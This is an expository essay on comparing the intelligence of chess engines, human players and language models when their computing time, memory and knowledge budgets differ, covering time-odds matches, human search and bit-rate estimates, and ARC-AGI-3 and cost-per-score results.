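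Stockfish 8 is stronger than Leela when both get a little computing, but Leela is stronger when both get a lot. Giving two systems equal resources therefore may not settle which is stronger unless the amount is also specified.

### Matches at 50 to 1 and 100 to 1

When the same program stays stronger as budgets change, testers can measure its lead by giving the weaker program extra time. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tried this after hearing two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, say that engines had improved only because computers had become faster. Silver ran Komodo 8, a leading engine of 2014, on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. Silver measured the speed difference by timing how long Komodo took to search 20 half-moves deep on each machine.

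Komodo won four games and drew two. Its advantage was therefore probably greater than a factor of 50, although Silver, who had to enter the moves by hand, played only six games. One reader also doubted that a program from 2006 could make full use of a processor from 2014, which is Christiano's point about programs fitted to their machines.

Kovaci, in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (2026), gave Houdini 6, a former champion, 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds per move. Stockfish 18 had nine seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, and still won 65.5 to 34.5. Kovaci concluded that time odds "simply don't matter anymore".

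Kovaci's results show that a larger budget can change which program scores higher. In an earlier tournament, Houdini had five times as long as its opponents and finished last with 13.5% of the points. With 100 times as long, it scored 52.5% in 240 games against 20 newer programs, which were not exactly the same opponents as before. It also had 512 megabytes for its table of searched positions, while they had 16, so the test combined extra memory with extra time.

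### Equivalent time odds

A match at fixed odds shows only whether the true factor is higher or lower than the one the tester chose. Stockfish's developers instead vary the odds until the two programs draw level. They call the resulting factor the equivalent time odds. They compared Stockfish 14 with Stockfish 17, using two base times for Stockfish 17, ten seconds per game and 60 seconds per game, plus a hundredth of that time per move:

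| Stockfish 14's time | Stockfish 17's lead, ten-second games | Stockfish 17's lead, 60-second games |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 165 | 164 |
| 4 times as long | 42 | 88 |
| 6 times as long | 7 | 63 |
| 8 times as long | −18 | 46 |

In the ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needs a little over six times as long to match Stockfish 17. For the 60-second games, the developers put the factor at about 16. That figure must be an extrapolation if these were their only matches, because Stockfish 17 was still 46 points ahead when Stockfish 14 had eight times as long.

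Whether Stockfish 17's advantage grows with longer games depends on whether it is measured in Elo points or time. With equal time, its Elo lead is practically the same in short and long games, but the equivalent time odds are nearly three times as large in the long ones, because each doubling of time adds fewer points there. The short-game odds are a factor of 6, or about 2.6 doublings worth an average of 64 points each, while the long-game odds are a factor of 16, or four doublings worth an average of 41 points each.

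Time odds have a clear advantage over Elo points because they don't depend on the rating scale. Two programs are level when each scores 50% against the other, and any sensible scale, including Elo, converts that score into a difference of zero. Doubling all rating differences, or stretching the large ones and squeezing the small ones, would change the 165-point lead but not the time at which it disappears.

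Time odds also depend less on the opening positions than Elo leads do. The developers repeated the matches with a second set of openings that led to more draws. With equal time, Stockfish 17's lead in the ten-second games fell from 165 Elo points to 108. Stockfish 14 then needed between four and six times as long to match it, instead of between six and eight. The new openings cut the Elo lead by about a third but the time odds, estimated by interpolation, by only about a fifth.

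Even so, no single figure gives the time odds between two programs. The factor depends on the length of the game and on which program's time stays fixed, and the same matches show both effects. Stockfish 17 needs about ten seconds to match Stockfish 14 with 60 seconds, a factor of 6. When Stockfish 17 has the 60 seconds, Stockfish 14 needs about 16 minutes to match it, a factor of 16. These are the two halves of Christiano's test, and they give different factors even for two fairly recent versions of one program.

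The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in positions or in time. *Some fun with Komodo 8*, a forum discussion, estimates that Shredder 6 from 2002 had to examine about 40 times as many positions as Komodo 8 to play equally well. Shredder also took about twice as long per position, so it needed about 80 times as long overall. The factor of 40 reflects how well each program chose and evaluated positions, and the factor of 80 also includes the difference in speed.

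Testers can't simply multiply the time factors from separate matches. Suppose an old program plays as well as Stockfish 14 when it has five times as long, and Stockfish 14 plays as well as Stockfish 17 when it has six times as long. It follows that the old program needs 30 times as long as Stockfish 17 only if Stockfish 14 had the same amount of time in both matches. If Stockfish 17 has ten seconds, Stockfish 14 needs 60, so the old program's factor of five must be measured in games where Stockfish 14 has 60 seconds. A factor measured in games where Stockfish 14 has only ten seconds could be much too low.

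## How people compare with machines that have more speed and memory

Kasparov lost to Deep Blue by one point, although the machine examined 200 million positions per second and he probably examined only a few per minute. Until the 1990s the best people played chess better than every computer, so a system that searches very little can still be the better player. It is less clear whether people are slow, because that depends on which steps one counts.

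### A few positions per minute

Psychologists ask chess players to think aloud to find out how many positions they examine. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave 48 Swiss players the same position and up to 30 minutes to choose a move. The masters mentioned 58 positions on average, at a rate of 4.8 per minute. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found decades earlier that even grandmasters rarely examined more than 100. In another experiment that Gobet cites, the strongest players averaged 23 positions, and masters averaged 52. But the count depends heavily on the position. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, mention a study with very complex positions in which players sometimes examined ten times as many as in earlier research.

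A master who examines 4.8 positions per minute is about 2.5 billion times slower than Deep Blue and up to 250,000 times slower than the phone that ran Pocket Fritz. People probably consider some positions too briefly to mention them, but even if they examined 100 times as many as they reported, Deep Blue would still be 25 million times as fast.

Counting chess positions is a poor way to compare two programs, and a worse way to compare a program with a person. People may well perform more elementary steps per second than the machines that match them. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites a 1989 estimate that the brain carries out between 10^12 and 10^15 logical operations per second. By Hippke's first estimate, Stockfish 8 needed only 68 million instructions per second to play at Kasparov's level. Kasparov's brain would then have been between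 15,000 and 15 million times as fast as that computer. The ratio is very rough, because nerve cells don't execute instructions and much of a player's brain is busy with other things. Still, anyone who marks systems down for using more resources should hesitate before giving people extra credit for being slow.

Gobet's experiment also compares players who searched about the same amount. Players with an average rating of 1903 mentioned 57 positions, almost as many as the masters, whose average rating was 2317, but the masters chose clearly better moves. The masters considered about three possible first moves, which were better candidates than the six or seven the weaker group considered. The experiment had only 12 players in each group and used a single position, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in how much they searched. But a difference in search of a few per cent can't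 explain a gap of 400 rating points.

### Seven chunks

People can hold very little in immediate memory, about seven chunks according to Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026). A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one, such as a familiar word or a common arrangement of chess pieces.

Knowledge increases how much fits into memory. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) describes experiments in which players saw a position for a few seconds and then tried to rebuild it. Masters did far better than weaker players when the position came from a game, but hardly better when the pieces were placed at random. The masters apparently knew more chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces, but could not hold more of them in memory at once. Computer simulations suggest that a grandmaster needs to know at least 300,000 chunks.

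Picking one chunk out of 300,000 takes about 18 bits, so seven chunks hold about 127 bits. Stockfish's default table of searched positions holds about a million times as much. But 127 bits is too low a figure for a whole game, because players also form new long-term memories while they play. Some can play several games at once without seeing the boards. One simulation of chess memory assumes that a person takes 50 milliseconds to put a known chunk into short-term memory and eight seconds to create a new one.

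A small memory slows people down, as it does a chess engine. De Groot noticed that chess players kept returning to lines they had already analysed, and he thought they did so partly to make up for what they had forgotten.

### Ten bits per second

People also respond to very little of the information that reaches them, at least when they act deliberately. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

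Taking information in is no faster. In one competition, contestants study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to study one, a rate of

65 bits / 5.5 seconds ≈ 11.8 bits per second.

A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second.

The senses collect far more than this. Each eye has six million cone cells, and each cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. People therefore use only about one bit in every 100 million that their senses supply. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the lower figure includes only distinctions that affect the task. When someone types, for example, it includes which key they press but not slight differences in how hard they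 press it, because only the choice of key changes the text.

The estimate of 10 bits per second is only an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister's list ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. The estimate also depends on what one counts. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds but about 13 at the level of words.

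The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski have a more basic objection. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the control of standing and walking would give a vastly higher rate, although he accepted the figure for conscious tasks. The objection matters a great deal when comparing a person with a robot at football, but little in chess, where a move carries about five bits and a player may think about it for minutes.

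It is also unclear how far better equipment could change the limit. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* notes that the estimates come from people using their natural bodies and fixed devices such as keyboards. Zheng and Meister predict that someone with a brain implant would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second. If they are right, the technology in Deutsch's plan to speed people up would have to speed up thinking itself. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the slowness to people's inability to think about several things in parallel, as when chess grandmasters weigh possible moves one at a time.

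The low rate would also limit how much a person could know. Someone who learned 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes. The total is less than a three-thousandth of the seven-piece endgame tables, and a tiny fraction of the brain's maximum synaptic storage, about 50 terabytes. This calculation assumes that people learn little unconsciously, so it is no more certain than the estimate of 10 bits per second.

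Testers can equalise the speed of output without equalising anything else. Computer players may compete with people at the video game StarCraft only if they are limited to a rate of action that people can sustain. A program that wins under this rule can't have won by acting faster, but it may have won by thinking faster or practising more.

### Less time for each move

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, concluded that recognising familiar situations contributes much more to top-level chess skill than looking ahead. They examined games that Kasparov played simultaneously against teams of up to eight grandmasters and international masters. Kasparov had to divide his time among all the games, while each opponent had only one. If he played well mainly because he looked ahead, he should have played much worse with so little time. He still performed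 like one of the six or so best players in the world, only slightly below his usual level.

Stockfish 8 depended heavily on search, yet it lost only 34 points when Hippke first cut its search to a quarter, so a small loss of strength doesn't establish that a player relies little on search. Kasparov's results likewise suggest that his last minutes of thought added little, but his first few seconds of looking ahead may have added a lot. These results also come from a single player, who could save time by playing prepared openings quickly.

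In 2003, psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared how often chess grandmasters blundered in normal games, with about three minutes per move, and in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds per move. The rate rose from 5.02 to 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in the rapid games. For games of 40 moves, that is one blunder per player in every five normal games and one in every three or four rapid games.

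Players made 36% more blunders when they had only a sixth of the time. Chabris and Hearst took this increase as evidence that search matters. Gobet and Charness find it more natural to stress how small the increase is for such a large cut in time, and think it shows the importance of recognition. The data fit both readings. Counting blunders can reveal a decline that affects all players equally, but it misses smaller errors and can't show whether a player searched too little or failed to recognise something.

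Burns (2004) compared players' results in blitz chess, where each side has about five minutes for the whole game, with their ordinary ratings. Blitz results predicted the ratings well, so much of what makes some players better than others must work quickly. But this method can't show how much worse everyone plays in blitz, because ratings reflect only the differences between players. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, cite Burns among several studies in which both experts and novices tended to make better moves with more time.

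Another way to separate recognition from search is to make the positions unfamiliar. In 1982, Holding and Reynolds showed chess players partly random positions for eight seconds. Stronger players remembered these positions no better than weaker ones, but they chose better moves after a few minutes' thought. Familiar patterns were therefore not their only advantage. A later experiment by Schultetus and Charness complicates this result, because the stronger players did remember the positions better once they had worked on them. The researchers think these players formed new patterns while thinking.

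The balance between calculation and knowledge also depends on the task. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Human Problem Solving*, Bratko, Hristova and Guid (2016) gave chess players tactical problems that required them to notice a promising idea and then calculate whether it worked. The ability to calculate separated successful from unsuccessful players better than knowledge of chess patterns did. However, such problems always contain something worth calculating, and many positions in ordinary games do not.

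### A hundred thousand opening moves

Chess players can also save time by playing moves from memory. Chassy and Gobet estimated how many opening moves players know by analysing 76,562 games from 2008. In each game they looked for the first move that departed from the openings in a database, and assumed that the player who made it had known the opening up to that point. Masters followed known openings for 18 half-moves on average, while players rated between 1600 and 1799 followed them for about 14.

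To turn this depth into a number of moves, suppose that a master playing White always prepares one move and expects three replies. The master then learns 1 first move, 3 replies, 3 answers to them, 9 further replies and so on, which adds up to 39,364 moves over 18 half-moves. The same method gives 59,046 for Black, so the total is 98,410.

The estimate of about 100,000 assumes three replies. With two, the total falls to 3,577. If the master also prepares two moves of their own in each position, it rises above a million. Chassy and Gobet consider 100,000 plausible because two strong masters seemed to remember about 30,000 half-moves from their own recorded games. They acknowledge that players may find known moves without having learned them, or may leave a known opening on purpose.

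At five bits per move, 100,000 opening moves would take up about 60 kilobytes, a tiny amount of memory for a computer, but learning them takes a person years of study. The memorized moves store the results of earlier thinking, as a chess engine's neural network does, and Chassy and Gobet describe opening knowledge as "compiled search".

This knowledge also gives players more time. Known openings made up about 21% of the moves in Chassy and Gobet's sample, so a player who made these moves instantly would have about 27% more time for each of the others. Knowing the typical patterns of an opening also helps later in the game. In an experiment that Chassy and Gobet cite, players did about 200 rating points better with positions from openings they specialised in than with those from other openings. The players' brains were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from knowledge.

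### Slow moves and bad moves

How well people play chess also depends on how they divide their time among the moves. Russek and colleagues studied this in 12.5 million games from Lichess. For each position, they used Stockfish to find one move with a very shallow search and another with a search to depth 15. They measured how much the second move improved the player's chance of winning over the first. If both searches gave the same move, the measured value of further thought was zero.

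People spent more time on positions where the deeper search helped more. In games with 60 seconds per side, they took about 0.67 seconds longer over a move when deeper search could improve their chances by 40 percentage points than when it could not help. In games with 600 seconds per side, the difference was about 6.7 seconds. Both differences are about 1% of a player's total time. Stronger players matched their thinking time more closely to its benefits. Two players with the same amount of time can therefore differ in how well they use it, much as two engines can differ in which lines they search.

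In May 2026, the economists Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter reported in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* that professional chess players' faster moves were better on average. They timed moves in face-to-face tournaments and used a chess engine to judge their quality. According to Silicon Canals, the sample was more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 games between players rated 2500 or higher. A 2022 working paper, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, had already found the same pattern in about 80,000 moves.

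Slower moves can be worse on average even when thinking longer improves them, because players spend more time on harder positions. Suppose a player finds a good move in 90% of easy positions after one minute. In hard positions, the player finds one 40% of the time after one minute and 60% after ten. A sensible player spends one minute on the easy positions and ten on the hard ones, so the quick moves are good 90% of the time and the slow ones only 60%. The headline Neuroscience News gave the story, "Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions", therefore doesn't follow from the slower moves being worse.

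Sunde and colleagues partly allowed for this by taking account of time pressure, how complex each position was for an engine and how much the possible moves differed in value. Faster moves were still better. But whatever its complexity for an engine, a position may be easy for a player who has seen something similar and baffling for one who hasn't. Sunde and colleagues similarly suggest that a player who thinks for a long time may be finding the position harder than it objectively is. They also found that players under greater time pressure made worse moves, which would be surprising if thinking longer made moves worse.

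To measure the effect of thinking time itself, an experimenter would have to set the time for each move at random, so that hard positions didn't get more of it. Even then, the result would apply only to the players and time limits tested, just as one part of an engine's performance curve applies only to that engine and that range of time limits.

### How solution time grows

Comparing how many seconds people and machines take to solve a problem favours whichever has the faster hardware. Another method is to give each system increasingly large problems and compare how quickly the solution time grows. If a system takes a × n seconds to solve a problem of size n, doubling its speed halves a, but a problem ten times as large still takes ten times as long.

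A person with a better program can search a long enough alphabetical list in less time than a much faster computer, because the number of steps the person needs grows more slowly with the length of the list. Suppose a computer makes a billion comparisons per second but reads the list from the top, while a person makes one comparison per second and halves the list each time. For a million names, the computer needs about half a thousandth of a second on average and the person needs about 20 seconds. For a trillion names, the computer needs over eight minutes on average and the person needs about 40 seconds.

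van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional signatures of computation*, proposed in October to compare people, conventional programs and even quantum computers in this way. Their method needs only the solution times, so it works for systems whose inner workings are unknown. They tried it on 94 people, who had to find a small face made of 49 black and white pixels in a background of random black and white pixels. The pictures ranged from 400 pixels to almost 320,000. The researchers also timed the same people on a bright pink target, which is easy to spot in a picture of any size, and subtracted these times to remove delays from drawing the picture and moving the mouse.

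The study compared the people with three models of visual search. The first checked places at random. The second always checked the place it currently rated most likely to contain the target. The third was a small neural network that moved a window of 90 by 90 pixels around the picture and looked a second time whenever the first look indicated that the window contained the face.

The average search time grew roughly in proportion to the number of pixels for all three models and for the most-tested person, who did 1,398 searches. This growth didn't distinguish the systems. The times rose at different rates per pixel, but these rates couldn't be compared because the researchers measured the person's time in seconds and each model's time in its own steps, which aren't equivalent across models.

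van Valkenhoef and colleagues then looked at how widely the times varied from one search to the next. The neural network's pattern was the closest to people's, and the random model's was the furthest away. This is some evidence about how people search, though the researchers warn that different methods can produce similar patterns. It doesn't make the network smarter than the other two models, since the test was about resemblance to people.

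Comparing how solving time grows with task size removes constant differences in speed, which helps in judging programs. But a person who finds a target in ten seconds and a machine that finds it in a thousandth of a second get the same result if both take twice as long for a picture twice the size. The method works only for tasks whose size testers can vary, and ordinary chess, with its fixed board of 64 squares, has no obvious size to increase. It also works only over the range of sizes that people can manage.

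## Which language model is smarter when budgets differ

The operator of a chess engine can change one resource and keep the rest fixed. Language models are harder to compare because the company that trained a model controls some of its resources, the tester controls others, and training mixes the program with the knowledge. The budget can also matter a lot. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on a set of unfamiliar games in one setup and 100% in another, and its closest rival scored between the two.

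### The four resources in a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write one token, it performs roughly two operations for each adjustable parameter it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens per second therefore performs about 10 trillion operations per second. A thousand copies working at once together perform a thousand times as many. Users can buy this kind of parallel work on a smaller scale. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) describes an "ultra mode" that delegates work instead of leaving it to a single model.

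Most current models also write private reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000 runs at the same speed but does ten times as much computing on the question.

The model's memory is mainly its context window. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the window held 175,000 characters in the setup the ARC Prize foundation used in mid-2026 for ARC-AGI-3, its test with unfamiliar games. Each turn shows the model a grid of 64 by 64 squares, which takes at least 4,096 characters to write out, so the window had room for at most 42 full grids. Notes can extend this memory. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) had the model record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which it could still open after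 the window filled up.

Each square has one of 16 colours, so a grid carries 16,384 bits of input, while picking a square to click takes only 12 bits of output. The model's harness, the software around it, determines what reaches the model, which tools it can use and what information carries over from one request to the next. The harness therefore affects memory as well as input-output.

A model's knowledge is in its parameters. Frieder's model has 176 billion parameters, which would take up 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Frieder removed some and stored many of the others at three bits each, so the model could play the games on a single graphics card.

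A language model's parameters contain its methods as well as its knowledge. Stockfish's operator can replace the evaluation file and keep the search procedure, but nobody can cleanly remove what a language model knows about chemistry and leave its way of reasoning unchanged. Testers therefore can't give two models equal knowledge, so they can't directly observe quality, which is the difference that would remain if the models' knowledge were equal.

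### More reasoning in place of more training

A model does a limited amount of computing per token, so a long calculation may not fit into a single token. If the model writes down intermediate results, it can spread the calculation over thousands of tokens. A less trained model can then work out an answer that a better trained one would produce immediately, much as Stockfish can search a chess endgame instead of looking it up.

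Repeated attempts can also make up for less training. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and something such as a proof checker can recognise a correct solution, then

chance of success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt needs 22 attempts to have more than a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If further training raised its chance per attempt to 50%, it would need only four. For any high target, where rounding to whole attempts matters little, the less trained model needs about 6.6 times as many attempts.

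Whether further training or extra attempts are cheaper depends on the number of problems, since a company trains a model once but pays for extra attempts on every problem. If further training costs $10 million and saves ten cents per problem, it pays for itself after 100 million problems. A popular chatbot reaches that number quickly, but extra attempts are cheaper for a laboratory with one hard problem.

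If p is zero for a fifth of the problems, the model can't score above 80%, however many attempts it gets. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so later attempts add less than the formula predicts. Without a checker, the model has to choose among its own answers, and the most common one may be wrong.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports an early measurement, in which a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on an older set of puzzles and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. About seven and a half doublings of computing therefore roughly halved its failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Later models show a similar pattern. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the lines connecting each model's results at different reasoning settings typically flatten as thinking time increases.

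Newer models can also do better with less time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These results don't show how much reasoning can substitute for training, because that would require Sol's scores across a range of times. Sol might need several hours per task to reach 72.6%, or it might never do so. The two models may also differ in size and in the chips they run on.

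### A ceiling set by memory

More reasoning can stop helping because the system is short of something else. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version than 6.2, at six reasoning settings in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of long conversations, a feature OpenAI calls compaction.

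The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed. A model gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, with the cost of each complete run:

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
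| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard setup, going from medium to high reasoning added 16 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, but the next two steps added only 4.5 and 3.4. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard setup, so the shrinking gains did not mean it was near its limit. With reasoning turned off, the adapter should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the 34 points presumably came from a fuller record of the game. Beyond high reasoning in the standard setup, more computing helped the model little, as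 with the IBM machines that reached their memory limit.

The table also shows that a reasoning setting is not a reliable measure of budget, since in the standard setup a run with maximum reasoning cost about half as much as one with none. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model that reasons more about each action probably needs fewer actions, and each action adds to the cost.

The extra memory also reduced computation. Across the games that Astra solved in both setups, the adapter runs were 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens, when its reasoning was preserved and old material was condensed. The earlier harness had discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could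 still see past moves and brief notes, but lost the oldest ones once the window was full.

### Claude Fable 5.2 against GPT-6.2 Astra

The newer models improved in the standard setup, but the choice of setup still makes a large difference. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% there and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives a slightly higher figure for Fable from results released on 4 December:

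| Model | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable scores highest if all three models use the standard setup. Astra's 100% is higher than Fable's 81.2%, but Astra had extra memory and Fable did not.

Fable would probably do much better with similar help, since other Claude models have. Strands Agents, which makes free software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 99% for two older Claude models and 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its harness has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. The paper's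 scores are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues used the public games and, when a model scored below 80 on a game, reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Still, nearly perfect scores are clearly not limited to OpenAI's models.

The standard setup may not treat the models equally either. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning preserved, so they have had less practice working without it. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize's original harness used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features Claude's connection already had. ARC Prize defends its standard setup as a consistent comparison across companies and thinks that a future general AI should be able to solve the games in it. This position is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a model copes with little memory. Deciding what to write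 down is a useful skill, and GPT-6 Astra developed its own compact notation for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for moves that change the lengths of two mechanisms.

These scores mean different things under the four views of intelligence. If resources count as part of intelligence, Astra with the adapter is a smarter system than Astra without it, and Fable should be tested with the best equipment its own maker can supply. We then also have to decide which tools belong to the system. In another harness, Astra could run code, and for one maze game it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its trials had no scratch pad or way to run code.

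If resource use counts against a system, using the adapter is still justified, because it raised GPT-6 Astra's score and lowered the bill at every reasoning setting. The ARC-AGI-3 score already accounts for the experience a system needs, which Chollet's definition emphasises. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The score leaves out computing, which is hard to compare between models and people. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each game completed. The electricity to run a brain for that long would cost about 0.067 cents per game. The session fee is about 19,000 times the electricity cost, so a model could easily look cheaper than a person by one measure and more expensive by the other.

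Astra leads Gemini by 20.5 points in the standard setup but by only 2.5 with adapters. This narrowing fits Deutsch's view that general minds differ only in speed, memory and knowledge, if these models are general minds at all. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so even a large remaining difference could not show up. The gap in the standard setup could also exist because the models learned different things about taking notes, which Deutsch would call a difference in knowledge.

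The comparison lacks Fable's score with an adapter. Astra scored 100% with one, so Fable can at best tie. If Fable also scored 100%, it would dominate Astra on this test, because it leads in the standard setup. With any lower score, neither model would dominate the other.

### Scores and prices

A company choosing a model can pick the setup that suits it, and usually wants to know what a given level of performance costs. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index and the smaller Muse Ember at 36. Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task, so it gets about 41 times as many points per dollar. If Ember's 36 points cost one dollar, Wonder's extra 8 cost another 49. Ember suits someone with many easy tasks, but Wonder is worth the higher price for a task that only it can do, if the result is valuable enough.

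At the top of the same index, the ranking depends on how much the user will spend. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 at its maximum reasoning setting. At the next setting down, Fable drops to 62 and ties with its rivals, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra costs $4 per task on the index, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), and Mowshowitz places it on the Pareto front of cost and score. Fable at its maximum setting is also on that front, since no model scores higher. OpenAI's own graphs for other tests mostly show similar top scores for the two companies' models, with OpenAI's reaching any given score much more cheaply. Mowshowitz warns, however, that OpenAI chose which graphs to display.

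Models with the same price per token can differ in price per task. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 all cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But on a software engineering test by the company Snorkel AI, Fable 5.1 cost $7.91 per checkpoint (one stage of a task) at a high reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra cost $3.87. Since the token prices are equal, most of the difference must come from how many tokens each model used.

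Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* also contains a pair of curves that cross. It gives several success rates for each model, and this is the one labelled "iso solve":

| Reasoning setting | Claude Opus 5.5 | Cost per checkpoint | GPT-6 Astra | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 29.59% | $0.99 | 29.08% | $1.33 |
| Extra high | 27.55% | $4.17 | 31.63% | $3.87 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is better and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra at the medium setting, but the reverse is true at the higher setting. A buyer with about a dollar to spend per checkpoint would choose Opus, and one with four dollars would choose Astra.

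The crossing is weak evidence, though. The percentages are all consistent with a total of 196 checkpoints, which would make Opus's lead at the medium setting 58 to 57. Even Astra's lead at the higher setting, 62 to 54, could easily be due to chance. The curves don't cross on Snorkel's other two success rates. Astra leads at both settings on the strictest, and Opus leads at both on the most lenient. Astra also ran on different versions of its harness at the two settings, which adds to the uncertainty.

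Extra reasoning may improve results very little. In the same figures, Opus cost more than four times as much at the higher reasoning setting and solved four fewer checkpoints. That drop could also be chance, but nothing in the data justifies paying for the higher setting.

A model that uses fewer tokens and less time when it succeeds can also succeed less often. In another comparison by Snorkel AI, Claude Fable 5.1's typical successful run used 58% fewer output tokens and took 36% less time than Claude Opus 5's, but Opus succeeded more often. Opus also hit the time limit more often, though most of the runs that timed out still earned full marks because the work was already done. Snorkel therefore doesn't consider Fable a strict upgrade.

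Small systems can do surprisingly well if developers build them for one kind of test. Frieder's agents scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition after nine hours on a single graphics card, which would cost at most a few tens of dollars to rent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower in ARC Prize's standard setup, although the games and the harness were different. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test. Both systems' results per dollar look excellent, but those results come from a narrow range of tasks, as Deep Blue's did, and the price of a run leaves out the cost of preparing for it.

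Even a lead on a broad index may not carry over to a particular job. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra beats Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall index by 166 to 164 but trails it on software engineering by 164 to 167. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on the index, fell short of the standard Epoch expects from an employee.

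### Ten thousand agents

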